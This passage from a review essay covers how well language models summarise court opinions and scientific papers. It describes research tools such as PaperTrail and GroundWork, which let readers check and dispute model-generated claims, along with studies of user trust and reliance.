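| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.722 | 28.7% | 3.1% | 0.797 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.725 | 27.8% | 3.2% | 0.806 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.710 | 29.5% | 3.6% | 0.759 |
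| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.539 | 46.9% | 4.9% | 0.628 |
| Mistral-8B | 0.608 | 40.4% | 3.7% | 0.697 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.678 | 33.1% | 3.3% | 0.793 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.639 | 36.5% | 4.2% | 0.740 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.545 | 45.1% | 5.7% | 0.631 |
| Human authors | 0.982 | | | 0.813 |

When summarising court opinions, every model omitted far more facts than it got wrong. The researchers asked for summaries as long as the human ones, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. Opinions are harder to summarise than papers because arguments make up only about 8 per cent of an opinion's text but two-thirds of the human summaries. The human summaries' score of 0.982 is high almost by definition, because the arguments counted as salient are those that the human summaries contain.

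The models drew mostly on the beginning and end of each text. They tended to cover an opinion less well when its salient arguments came later, but the correlations were weak, between −0.14 and −0.21 across the full set of opinions, and the papers showed no consistent pattern. The models also preserved a court's conclusions better than its issues and reasons.

Prompting the four models to focus on the key arguments did not solve the problem. Two improved slightly on the opinions, and all four did worse on the papers.

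### Results from newer models

The Llama and Qwen models in that test date from 2024 and are now outdated. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (Elaraby, Elhady and Litman, 2026) applied the same measure to newer models on the same 1,049 opinions. GPT-5-mini scored 0.742 and Qwen3-14B 0.738, hardly better than the older Qwen models, although the two set-ups differed slightly. Qwen3-8B scored about 0.66, omitting 30 per cent of facts and getting 12 per cent wrong. Training it on summaries by Qwen3-14B raised its score to 0.78, which suggests that models can learn to omit less. For the small models in general, about ten examples brought most of the gain.

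In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, summarise 100 civil-rights lawsuits. They checked the summaries against a list of 26 items that experts want in a case summary, such as the parties, the remedies sought and any settlement, rather than against argument roles. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Of the details it gave for these items, 66.6 per cent matched the human summary, but it covered only 55.3 per cent of the details in the human summary. The models had the checklist in their instructions and still left items out. When the researchers had models work through the documents in pieces and fill in the checklist as they went, coverage rose by an average of 28 percentage points. This suggests that models can find much of the missing material if they look for it item by item.

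None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so current rates of omission may be lower.

### Who decides which arguments matter

The main objection to measuring omission is that someone must first decide what a summary should contain. If the expert in the assembly example had left the opposition leader's argument off the list, the same summary would have scored (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75 instead of 0.5.

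Elaraby and Litman rely on human experts to decide which arguments are salient. They accept that their measure depends on these judgements and suggest that future systems should identify salient arguments automatically. Elaraby and colleagues add that ARC treats all facts as equally important, although a fact's importance depends on what the reader needs the summary for.

Relying on experts is reasonable for comparing models, but it does not ensure that summaries represent the losing side. The three legal roles describe the court's reasoning, so the losing party's argument counts only if the court discusses it and the human summary includes it. A summary could therefore score 1.0 without saying what the losing party argued.

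Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing among the arguments by relying on parliament's own agenda. They count every argument that bears on a provision, whichever side made it. This is fairer to the losing side, but it still involves choices. An argument with no link to a provision doesn't affect the provisions' strengths, so a member's objection that the assembly is debating the wrong question would not count. They also gave all speech arguments the same base score. Changing that score to 0.15 or 0.25 did not alter the overall results, but this doesn't show which arguments deserve more weight than others.

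Anyone can read a checklist and object to an item, but a checklist cannot anticipate everything. Dou and colleagues found that 78 per cent of expert summaries contained facts outside their checklist, about seven on average, and had to score these separately. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a model on clinicians' summaries of medical records, written before language models became common. The model predicts which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would have included and flags those that a generated summary leaves out. It made these predictions better than a language model that the researchers simply asked to judge, but it probably also learned the clinicians' habits, including anything they regularly overlooked.

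A person who disputes a summary could also name the fact they think is missing. Karkehabadi and colleagues test for a chosen fact by changing it in the source, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measuring how much less likely a language model then finds the summary. The likelihood should drop if the summary depends on that fact. They tested whether the method could tell apart 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary contained the fact and the other omitted it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the best method that used only the text. But the score fell to about 0.6 when they corrected for the effect of merely rewording the source.

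The opposition leader could use such a test without first persuading an expert to add the argument to a list, but a score of 0.6 is too weak to settle a dispute. PaperTrail, a tool for researchers, more simply displays the omitted claims next to the answer and lets readers decide whether the omissions matter.

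## PaperTrail: showing researchers which claims a paper supports

PaperTrail is an experimental tool for researchers who ask a language model questions about a set of scientific papers. It splits the papers and the model's answer into claims and shows the two sets side by side, so a reader can see which parts of the answer the papers support and which relevant claims the answer leaves out. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool and a test of it with researchers at NASA. The researchers trusted the model less with PaperTrail than with ordinary source links, but they did not edit its text noticeably more.

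### How PaperTrail compares an answer with the papers

The first of three stages takes place before anyone asks a question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, goes through each paper one paragraph at a time and lists the claims it finds. The model's instructions include ten example claims and require each new claim to be a single statement that is faithful to the text, makes sense outside its paragraph and is specific enough to check against evidence.

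PaperTrail finds that evidence with SPECTER, a small model that turns scientific text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 when the texts are about the same thing and lower when they are not. PaperTrail treats any sentence in the paper whose similarity to a claim is above 0.75 as possible evidence for that claim, and stores it with its neighbouring sentences.

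The second stage starts when a researcher asks a question. One model reads the papers and writes an answer in prose. A second model splits the answer into claims and their evidence. A short program then finds the words of each claim in the answer so that the interface can highlight them.

In the third stage, PaperTrail matches the two sets of claims. A similarity search narrows the stored claims to those close to the question. Gemini selects the relevant ones and pairs them with claims in the answer that mean the same thing. PaperTrail then compares the answer's evidence with the papers' evidence and flags anything with a similarity below 0.55 as possibly unsupported. The team chose this lenient threshold after trials on five examples, partly because readers who see too many warnings may start to ignore them.

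The reader sees matched paper claims on teal cards and omitted ones on red cards. A bar shows the share of relevant claims that the answer covers. Clicking a claim in the answer highlights the matching card and greys out most of the other text.

Suppose the flood agency's report is one of the papers, and the model answers that the barrier cut flood losses by 40 per cent. If the first stage extracted "The barrier cut flood losses by 40 per cent in two dry years", Gemini checks whether the two claims mean the same thing. If it matches them, the reader gets a teal card and may notice the extra phrase on it. If the first stage dropped that phrase, the two claims match exactly and the reader can't tell from the card that anything is missing. Similarity scores would probably not help, because two sentences that differ by one phrase or number are still about the same thing.

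PaperTrail records only claims and evidence, not Toulmin's warrants, qualifiers and rebuttals. Even if the insurer's statement were among the papers, the interface would list it as another claim, not as an objection to the agency's claim. The published design also has no way for readers to correct a match or leave an objection for the next reader. In GroundWork, by contrast, people and a model edit the argument graph together.

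PaperTrail took about 90 seconds on average to answer a new question, mainly because it called models one after another. To reduce the wait, the team prepared answers to a bank of suggested questions in advance.

### How reliable the claims and matches are

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested how well PaperTrail extracts claims, using 50 paragraphs from SciClaimHunt and 50 abstracts from BioClaimDetect, two collections that come with lists of claims. An extracted claim counted as correct if its similarity to a listed claim was above 0.9. Precision is the share of extracted claims that match a listed one, recall is the share of listed claims that PaperTrail found, and F1 combines the two.

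| Collection | Who listed the claims | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciClaimHunt | The language model Llama-2-13B | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| BioClaimDetect | Human annotators | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The team expected these tests to understate precision, because neither collection lists every claim separately. BioClaimDetect's annotators marked whole sentences, which PaperTrail often splits into several claims, and some of these may match nothing on the list. When the team inspected the unmatched claims from BioClaimDetect, they found most of them valid. They attributed the lower recall on SciClaimHunt to noise in Llama's list, which is plausible for a model that old and small.

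More importantly, these scores cover only extraction. The team does not report how often the teal and red cards are right, although readers act on them. When PaperTrail flags a claim as unsupported, the answer may be wrong, or the stored evidence may be incomplete. Martin-Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that users cannot easily tell which.

Gemini also performs nearly every step. It answers the questions, extracts the claims and matches them, and it wrote the study's suggested questions and the drafts that participants edited. Extracting claims in a separate step doesn't make the check independent. If Gemini tends to overlook phrases like "in two dry years", it may do so both when it reads the report and when it writes the answer, and the two lists of claims will agree. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) cites a design principle from earlier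 research that a language model should not audit itself. PaperTrail could follow this principle fairly easily because its matching works on answers from any model.

### The study at NASA

The team excluded 12 of the 38 participants. Some had rushed through the tasks without using the tools or had entered gibberish, and others said that slow responses, which the team traced to a server problem, had kept them from engaging. The team decided whom to exclude without looking at the main results, but the exclusions may still make PaperTrail look a little better than it would in ordinary use. Of the remaining 26 participants, 24 held a master's degree or doctorate, and 21 used language models at least weekly.

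Each participant edited two drafts of about 300 words about four papers on Mars exploration, which few of them knew. One draft compared the papers' methods and findings. The other defended one of the papers, which participants were to treat as their own, against criticism from reviewers. Participants used PaperTrail for one task and a baseline for the other, and the team randomised the order. Like commercial chatbots, the baseline let participants click a highlighted sentence in an answer to see the passage behind it. The team suggested spending about 20 minutes on each task.

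The researchers measured reliance by how little of the draft a participant changed:

```
reliance  =  1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer version)
```

The count ignores very common words such as "the". A score of 1 means that the participant changed nothing that counts.

| Measure (average) | Source links | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 | .015 |
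| Reliance on the draft, 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | .313 |
| Confidence in the edits and final text, 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 | .525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | .026 |
| Workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | .838 |
| Clicks on source information | 8.26 | 12.47 | .137 |
| Questions to the model | 3.67 | 4.08 | .438 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the interface had no effect. Researchers usually treat values below .05 as significant, so only the falls in trust and usability are significant. The paper describes the rise in clicks as "marginally significant", but .137 is too high for that, and the team notes that the extra clicks could reflect confusion as easily as checking. With 26 people, the study may also have been too small to detect a modest effect on editing.

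### Why lower trust did not lead to more editing

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning an unfamiliar interface took attention away from the writing. Participants complained of clutter, and one said that the nested windows showed only a line or two at a time on a laptop. But participants rated the workload almost the same with both interfaces, which counts against this explanation. Time pressure is a more convincing reason why they edited little with either tool. More than half mentioned it, and one wrote that it had made them depend on the AI more and check less.

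Another possible explanation is that participants grew warier of the model but trusted PaperTrail to warn them of anything serious. They might then have left unflagged text alone, which the reliance score would count as accepting the draft uncritically. The study cannot test this because the researchers asked only about trust in the model, and some participants may not have distinguished the model from the interface.

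The team also wonders whether PaperTrail raised trust for some people and lowered it for others, so that opposite changes in editing cancelled out. If so, trust scores should have been more spread out with PaperTrail, but their standard deviation barely changed, from 1.22 to 1.24. Editing varied more, with the standard deviation of reliance rising from 0.21 to 0.29, so people may have responded differently for reasons other than trust.

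With source links, participants who trusted the model more also edited less, with a correlation of 0.57. With PaperTrail, the correlation was 0.06. The researchers take this as a sign that detailed evidence made participants' behaviour depend less on their general trust in the model. That would be useful, because a person's edits should depend on the particular claim. But correlations from 26 people are imprecise, and this was one of many the team calculated.

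All of these explanations assume that participants should have edited more, but if a draft was sound, they were right to leave it alone. The team did not report how many mistakes the drafts contained, and nobody assessed the quality of the edited texts.

An editor who corrects a claim can get a higher reliance score than one who leaves it uncorrected. Suppose a draft of 150 counted words includes the barrier sentence. One editor checks the report and adds "in two dry years", which inserts three counted words and gives a score of 1 − 3/153 = 0.98. Another editor replaces 40 words to improve the style but leaves the claim as it was, and gets 1 − 40/150 = 0.73.

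Participants' comments suggest that they were more likely to be over-relying on the drafts under time pressure than to be satisfied with their quality. One compared the model's output to the work of "an eighth grader", and another to that of a novice researcher. One admitted to reading none of the papers and judging the output "close enough to complete the task at hand". The edit scores alone cannot show over-reliance. A better test would plant known errors in the drafts and count how many of them people correct with each interface.

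The fall in trust is open to question too, because some of it may have been annoyance with the tool. PaperTrail was less usable, and in both conditions people who found the interface less usable also trusted the model less, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.73. The red cards may also have lowered trust in good answers, because a short answer to a question about four papers has to leave out some relevant claims.

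### Whether readers check citations

Few readers check ordinary citations, even when asked to judge an answer's accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, gave 12 undergraduates that task with nine chatbots and did not mention the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of students checking references, at about 22 per cent for hovering over them and 12 per cent for clicking on them. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5 and was high even for Qwen, whose references the researchers had rated the least accurate. The study was small and preliminary, and mouse movements don't show everything a person reads.

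A larger experiment found even less checking. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each in March 2024. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the real citations with random ones from other people's questions. Participants checked the citations in 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8 per cent). The study counted merely moving the mouse over a citation, which displayed its web address, as checking.

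People trusted answers with citations more than answers without, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Random citations raised trust less than real ones. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers with no citations. This suggests that even a glance at a source's address can undo the trust gained from an irrelevant citation. However, people chose whether to check, and those who did may have been more sceptical from the start.

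Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger randomised experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Adding reference links raised trust by about the same amount whether the links were valid or included invented or broken ones. The effect was larger for people without a college degree.

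The two experiments had different results on whether bad citations raise trust less than good ones. This may be because addresses taken from unrelated questions look out of place, while an invented reference can look right. Both experiments showed that a citation can make an answer more believable even if nobody reads the source. A link to the agency's report could make the barrier sentence more believable in the same way.

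Links had some benefit, because people who saw them clicked more and spent longer on the results than people who saw the same answers without links. But across the AI conditions, people who trusted the answers more spent less time on them. Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting of the model's certainty, which lowered trust even when some of it marked high confidence. PaperTrail's coloured cards might have a similar effect, which would be another reason not to read a fall in trust as better judgement.

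### What helps readers catch mistakes

An experiment on whether readers catch mistakes needs answers that the researchers know to be wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional model called Theta. Some answers were right and some wrong, and the researchers varied whether each came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither.

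Explanations made people more likely to accept answers, including wrong ones. Sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones, though they increased acceptance of right answers less than explanations did. This is better evidence for source links than the trust studies provide, because it distinguishes relying on right answers from relying on wrong ones. Sources still had a drawback, because people who saw sources, explanations or both felt more confident and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

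People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so, and the researchers had not added the contradictions on purpose, so those answers may have differed in other ways. Even so, the finding suggests that structured records could help by putting conflicting claims side by side. A reader could miss the conflict between "Losses fell because of the barrier" and "Losses fell as much where the barrier has no effect" when the two sentences are paragraphs apart.

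Layout also matters. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 18 people check summaries of 60 documents. All of them could see the summary's separate claims, the evidence for each claim, and a model's verdict on whether the evidence supported it. The arrangement of the documents varied between a plain list and a map.

One map arranged documents by the parts of the summary they related to, and the other grouped similar documents. With either map, people got an average of 8.61 out of ten tasks right, compared with 6.33 for the list. The map that followed the summary also cut the average time from 12.25 to 8.24 minutes. Most of the improvement came from tasks such as identifying the topics in the documents, which can help a reader notice omissions. The maps made little difference to finding contradicted claims and no significant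 difference to finding unsupported ones. Every layout already showed the model's verdicts, so arranging the documents better may have added little.

More evidence is not always better, either. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports an eight-person study in which participants found a tool's minimal extracts from the source more useful than passages from an ordinary search. One complained that the search passages did not explain "why this answer". Participants found long extracts hard to interpret even when they contained nothing superfluous, and went back to searching for keywords when the evidence was insufficient.

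These results favour short, specific evidence over PaperTrail's full set of cards. Martin-Boyle and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and propose showing simple links or the coverage bar first, and offering the detailed claims for complex or controversial questions. They also point out that people who edit a model's text rarely find out whether their changes made it more accurate, so they have little chance to learn when checking is worth the effort.

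### Different kinds of support

Readers who can check only a few claims need to know which ones to choose. A "supported" label gives little guidance, because it covers everything from an exact quotation to a debatable inference. Sarkar and colleagues propose replacing it with labels for how a statement relates to its source.

They asked four commercial systems for a fictional company's revenue in the second quarter of 2025. The source read "Total revenue reached $847.2 million". One system gave only the figure, and another quoted the phrase around it. A third rounded the figure to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote that revenue was $847.2 million, which assumes that the user's "revenue" means the report's "total revenue". A checker with two labels would mark all four as supported. The problem is worse for a question such as "Is Acme doing well?", because the model must first choose what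 counts as doing well.

Here are the kinds of support they suggest, applied to a source that says "Losses below the barrier were 40 per cent lower in the two years after it opened":

| Statement in the summary | Kind of support |
|---|---|
| "Losses below the barrier were 40 per cent lower" | Direct quotation |
| Flood losses downstream fell by two-fifths | Paraphrase |
| Losses fell by more than a third | Deduction |
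| The barrier cut flood losses by 40 per cent | Deduction that depends on an assumption |
| The barrier will reduce losses in future years | Induction |

The fourth label would show a reader that the statement rests on an assumption that isn't in the source, here that nothing else lowered the losses. This is the warrant that the insurer disputes. The label would be most useful if it also included the assumption, so that the insurer could object to it directly.

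The proposal is a short workshop paper, with no finished list of categories and no tests with readers. Sarkar and colleagues plan to collect candidate categories from theories of argument and language, including Toulmin's, and keep only those that annotators can tell apart reliably and that make a difference to readers. They would then label existing collections of correct and incorrect statements with these categories, measure how often people agree on the labels, and test whether language models can assign them.

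Agreement may be hard to reach because, as Sarkar and colleagues note, almost any inference depends on some unstated premise. In their example, a source says "The cat sat on the mat", and even concluding that an animal sat on the mat relies on knowing that cats are animals. If every such premise counts, the warning appears so often that readers learn to ignore it. The warning could be limited to doubtful premises, but the agency and the insurer would disagree about which premises are doubtful. The proposal also leaves open how to label a statement that draws on conflicting passages.

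The labels also describe only how a summary relates to its source. If the agency's report contains the sentence "The barrier cut flood losses by 40 per cent", a summary that repeats it should label it "direct quotation". A reader who uses the labels to decide what to check would probably skip that sentence, although the agency's reasoning depends on the same assumption.

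## GroundWork: an argument graph that people and a language model edit together

PaperTrail's users can inspect claims but cannot correct or connect them. GroundWork, an open-source research system, lets users build and edit an argument graph from a set of documents with a language model's help. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents the system as a tool for people who have to draw a defensible conclusion from many documents, such as lawyers, doctors and intelligence analysts. The model can search the documents and suggest additions to the graph, but a person must accept each suggestion before it becomes part of the argument.

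### A fixed graph of the documents and an editable graph of the argument

The user uploads documents and states what they want to find out. A language model reads each document one segment at a time and returns the parts of any argument it finds, each labelled with one of Toulmin's six roles. In a second pass, a model confirms, modifies or rejects the warrants and may adjust the strength of the qualifiers. GroundWork also checks whether the surrounding text supports each piece of grounds. It then links claims from different documents when the claims agree, repeat a finding, refine one another or conflict.

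The result is the corpus graph, which nobody can change during the analysis. The user works in a separate inquiry graph, which combines items from the corpus graph with items the user adds. Each item's type is either one of Toulmin's six roles or "theme", a named group of items. GroundWork stores each item's text, type and provenance (whether it came from the documents or was added later), and whether the user has confirmed, questioned or rejected it.

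The types limit which links are possible. A "backs" link, for example, can run only from backing to a warrant. A rebuttal can attack a claim, its grounds or a warrant, so each of the three kinds of objection in the barrier dispute has its own target. Warrants link to the claim, not to a particular piece of grounds, so if a claim has two pieces of grounds and two warrants, the links don't show which warrant belongs to which grounds.

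Suppose the model extracts "The barrier cut flood losses by 40 per cent" from the agency's report and drops "in two dry years". A user who opens the source passage and notices the missing words can add a qualifier to the inquiry graph and link it to the claim, but cannot edit the corpus graph. A later reader can therefore see both the model's version and the correction. Several people can also start from the same items and compare the arguments they build. If each could rewrite the items, two analysts might reach different conclusions only because one had altered the evidence.

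The drawback is that the next inquiry into the same documents starts with the same mistake, which its user has to notice again. The corpus graph may contain many such mistakes, because it already includes the model's judgements about warrants and qualifiers. For their examples, Vink and colleagues extracted the graphs with Qwen 2.5 14B, one of the small models that omitted many important facts in Elaraby and Litman's test on court opinions. Extraction is a different task, and Vink and colleagues did not measure how much their method misses.

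### The model proposes and a person accepts

GroundWork allows 13 operations on the inquiry graph, and the model can perform only one of them, RECORD, which stores something it has generated. The other 12 belong to the person. In the barrier dispute, a user might proceed like this:

| Who | Operation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Person | MATERIALIZE | Brings the agency's claim, loss figures and warrant into the inquiry graph |
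| Person | AUTHOR, then LINK | Writes the qualifier "in two dry years" and links it to the claim |
| Model | RECORD | Stores a proposed rebuttal of the warrant: losses fell as much upstream |
| Person | PROMOTE | Accepts the proposal, which now enters the graph |
| Person | ASSESS | Marks the rebuttal as confirmed after reading the insurer's statement |

The person can also relabel links, delete items and sort items into themes. If an operation breaks the rules, for instance by using a link that the types do not allow, the graph does not change.

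Although the model cannot rewrite the argument, it strongly influences what the user sees. It extracts the items and helps find those that bear on a claim. When a user compares claims, the model labels each item as supporting, attacking or neutral towards each claim, and GroundWork hides the neutral ones. The user decides what the argument says, but these labels take effect without anyone's approval and remain until the user overrides them.

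Acceptance can also hide the model's part in an argument, because an accepted proposal behaves like any other item. As Vink and colleagues describe it, the stored origin separates extracted items from later additions, but a reader could not tell from that alone whether a person or the model wrote an addition.

The rule protects users only if they check the proposals properly. In *ArgueMapper Assistant*, Lenz and Bergmann (2025) tested a similar division of labour with three computer science students, who turned news articles into argument graphs. Each student did 15 articles by hand and then 15 with proposals from GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 Turbo, which they could correct. With the proposals, the average time per 1,000 characters of text fell from five minutes to four, but the number of errors rose from 0.79 to 0.90. Most errors were missing statements or links of the wrong type. None of the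 students thought the assistant had made their graphs worse, and one thought it had made them better.

With only three students, the rise in errors may be due to chance. Practice may explain some of the time saved, because everyone used the assistant second. Newer models would probably make better proposals, but Lenz and Bergmann's warning that people may accept a model's structures without question also applies to GroundWork. The students found it easier to delete an unwanted statement than to add a missing one, and they preferred that the model extract too much rather than too little. Nothing prompts a person reviewing the model's proposals to look for what it left out.

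### A cancer drug that worked in mice

Interleukin-2 is a protein that makes immune cells multiply. High doses shrink tumours in some people with advanced skin or kidney cancer, but the side effects can be severe, so several teams have redesigned the protein to make it safer. Vink and colleagues describe how a researcher could use GroundWork to test the claim that adding a redesigned version to an existing immunotherapy helps patients. Their example uses six real papers: four preclinical studies that each test a different redesign in mice, a large trial of one redesign, bempegaldesleukin, in patients with advanced melanoma, and a review of the field.

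The researcher enters the claim and asks for relevant evidence. GroundWork returns 16 items that support the claim and four that oppose it. When she colours the items by document, she sees that this apparently strong support comes mostly from the four mouse studies, which supply 12 of the 16 items. Only one comes from the trial, which leaves three from the review. The trial item explains why the designers expected the drug to work, not what happened to the patients.

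One of the opposing items leads her to the trial's conclusion that the combination was no better than the existing drug alone, and from there to the figures:

| Outcome | Both drugs | Existing drug alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose tumours responded | 27.7% | 36.0% |
| Median survival without the cancer progressing | 4.17 months | 4.99 months |
| Patients with severe side effects from treatment | 21.7% | 11.5% |

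*Rethinking Oncologic Treatment Strategies with Interleukin-2* reports that the trial randomised 783 patients. The difference in progression could easily be chance (p = .40), and *Bempegaldesleukin Plus Nivolumab in Untreated Advanced Melanoma* (Diab, Gogas and colleagues, 2023) found no benefit on any of the three main measures, including overall survival.

The researcher next checks whether each item bears on her claim. Two of the four opposing items describe the toxicity of the original interleukin-2, which is why it was redesigned, so they are not evidence against the new drug. She marks the mouse results as questioned because they may be correct but not apply to patients. Without those two items and the 12 from the mouse studies, four items support the claim and two oppose it, so a majority still favours a claim that the only trial in the collection contradicts.

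The case for the drug relies on the warrant that, roughly, a treatment which works in mice will also work in patients. None of the six papers states this warrant, so GroundWork marks it as inferred and cannot link it to a passage. One of the four mouse studies, *A next-generation tumor-targeting IL-2 preferentially promotes tumor-infiltrating CD8+ T-cell response*, clearly relies on it. The researchers gave mice a redesigned interleukin-2 before removing their tumours, with seven mice in each group, and the treated mice lived longer. They concluded that such treatment could significantly improve the survival of patients with metastatic cancer.

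The researcher finds a passage in a preclinical paper warning that its results may not apply to people because species differ. She accepts this as a rebuttal of her claim, although it is an objection to the warrant and GroundWork would also let her record it as one. She then writes a narrower claim, that the redesign reduces toxicity and keeps its effect on tumours in mouse models, and adds a qualifier restricting it to animals. The documents support this claim but not the broad one. Her graph also records why she stopped counting the mouse results as evidence about patients, which a chatbot's revised paragraph would probably omit.

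Sorting evidence by document is crude, however. Sharma, Khong and colleagues (2020), in *Bempegaldesleukin selectively depletes intratumoral Tregs and potentiates T cell-mediated cancer therapy*, worked mostly with mice but also examined tumour samples from seven patients. After treatment, these samples contained fewer of the cells that restrain an immune attack, as in mice. This does not show that patients lived longer, but it is human evidence, and colouring by document groups it with the animal studies.

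The six documents also omit an earlier trial of the same combination, in which 52.6 per cent of 38 patients responded, according to *Individualized Treatment Strategy for Cutaneous Melanoma*. *Baseline biomarkers of efficacy and on-treatment immune-profile changes* points out that this trial had no comparison group, so it should count for much less than the later one. But without it, the researcher could wrongly conclude that nobody had seen promising results in patients. Diab and colleagues mention the earlier trial's success in their abstract, but the only supporting item GroundWork returned from their paper was the reason for the drug's design. Either the extraction missed the sentence about the trial or the search did not return it, and the researcher would have had to read the abstract to learn of the result.

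### Role, provenance and weight

To see how GroundWork compares with real work, Vink and colleagues held hour-long video sessions with four people they found through professional contacts: a data analyst at a consultancy, a business executive, a practising lawyer and an immunologist. They asked each person how they worked with documents, then demonstrated the system and discussed it.

The main finding was that an item's role in an argument does not determine how much it should count. The lawyer considers how recent a ruling is and which court made it, and a Supreme Court ruling can outweigh many from lower courts. The immunologist gives little weight to papers that have not passed peer review. The data analyst has to decide whether a diagram from 2019 still fits a text from 2026.

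Provenance is a separate matter again. A link to the source lets a reader check that the model copied a statement correctly, but a correct copy of a weak study is still weak evidence. The experts also used the source to judge how far to believe a statement. For the barrier, the three matters look like this:

| | The agency's loss figures | The insurer's upstream comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Grounds for the claim | Rebuttal of the warrant |
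| Provenance | A passage in the agency's report | A passage in the insurer's statement |
| Weight | Limited by the two dry years and the agency's interest | Depends on how alike the two stretches of river are |

Vink and colleagues recommend keeping the three separate. A model could collect facts such as a ruling's date or a paper's peer-review status, and the expert would decide how much they matter. The separation also makes disputes clearer. If a system merged everything into one score for the agency's figures, the insurer could not tell whether a low score reflected a poor source, a weak inference or a copying error.

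GroundWork does not yet follow this advice fully. It has no separate fields for authority, date or peer review, and a user can only confirm, question or reject an item. The tally of 16 to four also counts a line about the drug's design the same as the result of a trial with 783 patients. Adding weights would not be simple, because a lawyer and an immunologist would need different ones, and people on opposite sides of a dispute would choose different values.

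The sessions helped show what experts care about, but they did not test the system. Participants watched demonstrations and did not use GroundWork for their own work. Vink and colleagues did not measure whether it makes people's conclusions more accurate or their work faster, or compare it with an ordinary chatbot. They also wrote the cancer scenario themselves, so we do not know whether a real researcher would have thought to colour the items by document. All four participants were professionals, so the study provides no evidence about members of the public who want to dispute a summary.

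### Fixed types and the way experts work

The immunologist said that every argument in a scientific paper fits Toulmin's roles. The executive used the same terms differently, taking backing to mean existing knowledge, warrants to mean inferences from that knowledge, and grounds to mean a stimulus such as a new question or conversation. Two people can therefore use the same set of types and still classify the same statement differently. A user might then write a rebuttal to a statement that another user would not recognise as a warrant.

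The experts also work in different orders. The lawyer usually starts from a claim and searches for material, while the data analyst starts with fragments and gradually forms a picture. GroundWork can handle both, because users can add items in any order. A more serious concern is that the model sorts the material before the user begins. The data analyst described organising documents as "my way of learning to understand" them, and feared losing control by handing that over. The lawyer wanted the freedom to play around with the material.

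Vink and colleagues suggest that a future system could reveal or propose the structure gradually, so that people still do the parts they learn from. It could also keep the formal graph in the background while users work with looser notes. This second option might suit an analyst working alone, but it would make the argument harder for others to contest. If the analyst's real reason for rejecting the upstream comparison is in a private note, the insurer cannot reply to it.

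Some arguments do not fit the types. In another of Vink and colleagues' examples, an analyst asks whether the United States can end its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. The answer depends on whether new processing plants and factories can expand quickly enough. GroundWork has limited support for claims that hold only under a condition, so the analyst has to record the condition as something to watch. GroundWork also handles tables poorly, which matters for clinical trials and flood losses because their key figures are often in tables.

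GroundWork's types also have no separate place for the actor behind a claim, although the lawyer reported always asking where a source comes from and how credible it is. *How Much Can AI Understand* (2026) found that editors use six kinds of information to make sense of long group discussions: arguments, community norms, the context of those norms, people, the context of those people, and the topic. GroundWork's types are mainly for arguments.

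### Disputing the barrier claim in GroundWork

GroundWork analyses documents, not chatbot answers, so a reader who doubts the summary's sentence about the barrier would first upload the agency's report and the insurer's statement. They could then type in the sentence as a claim to test. Claims have their own area on the screen, which makes any claim the model extracted easy to find. Selecting a claim highlights the related grounds, warrants and rebuttals.

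It is also easy to trace when the agency's own report is in the collection. But if the only document is a newspaper article that quotes both the agency and the insurer, the reader has to open the passage to see who was speaking.

The insurer's objection fits better in GroundWork than in Nanoarguments, because a user can link it directly to the warrant. The agency's reply is harder to place. If the agency shows that the upstream towns had moved their houses, it is objecting to the insurer's rebuttal, but a "rebuts" link cannot connect two rebuttals. The user might have to choose a looser link, "undermines", which means only that one item weakens another.

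GroundWork shows some effects of an objection at once. In Vink and colleagues' third example, a lawyer defends the US Air Force against a claim that its failure to report a man's criminal record led to a mass shooting. When she sets aside everything from one official investigation, half of the evidence for the claim disappears. A reader could set aside the agency's report in the same way and see what support remains for the barrier. GroundWork updates the count and marks any earlier summary by the model as out of date.

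However, the reader has to rely on the language model again to read the revised graph and write a new overall judgement. Vink and colleagues describe no fixed rule that would force the judgement to change when a claim loses its only warrant. The model could mention the insurer's rebuttal and still write that the barrier works.

The objection stays in the reader's inquiry graph, where they can return to it months later. But Vink and colleagues leave collaboration between users to future work, so the agency has no built-in way to answer the objection, and the next person who asks the chatbot about the barrier will not see it.

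## Argumentative language models: computing a verdict from arguments for and against

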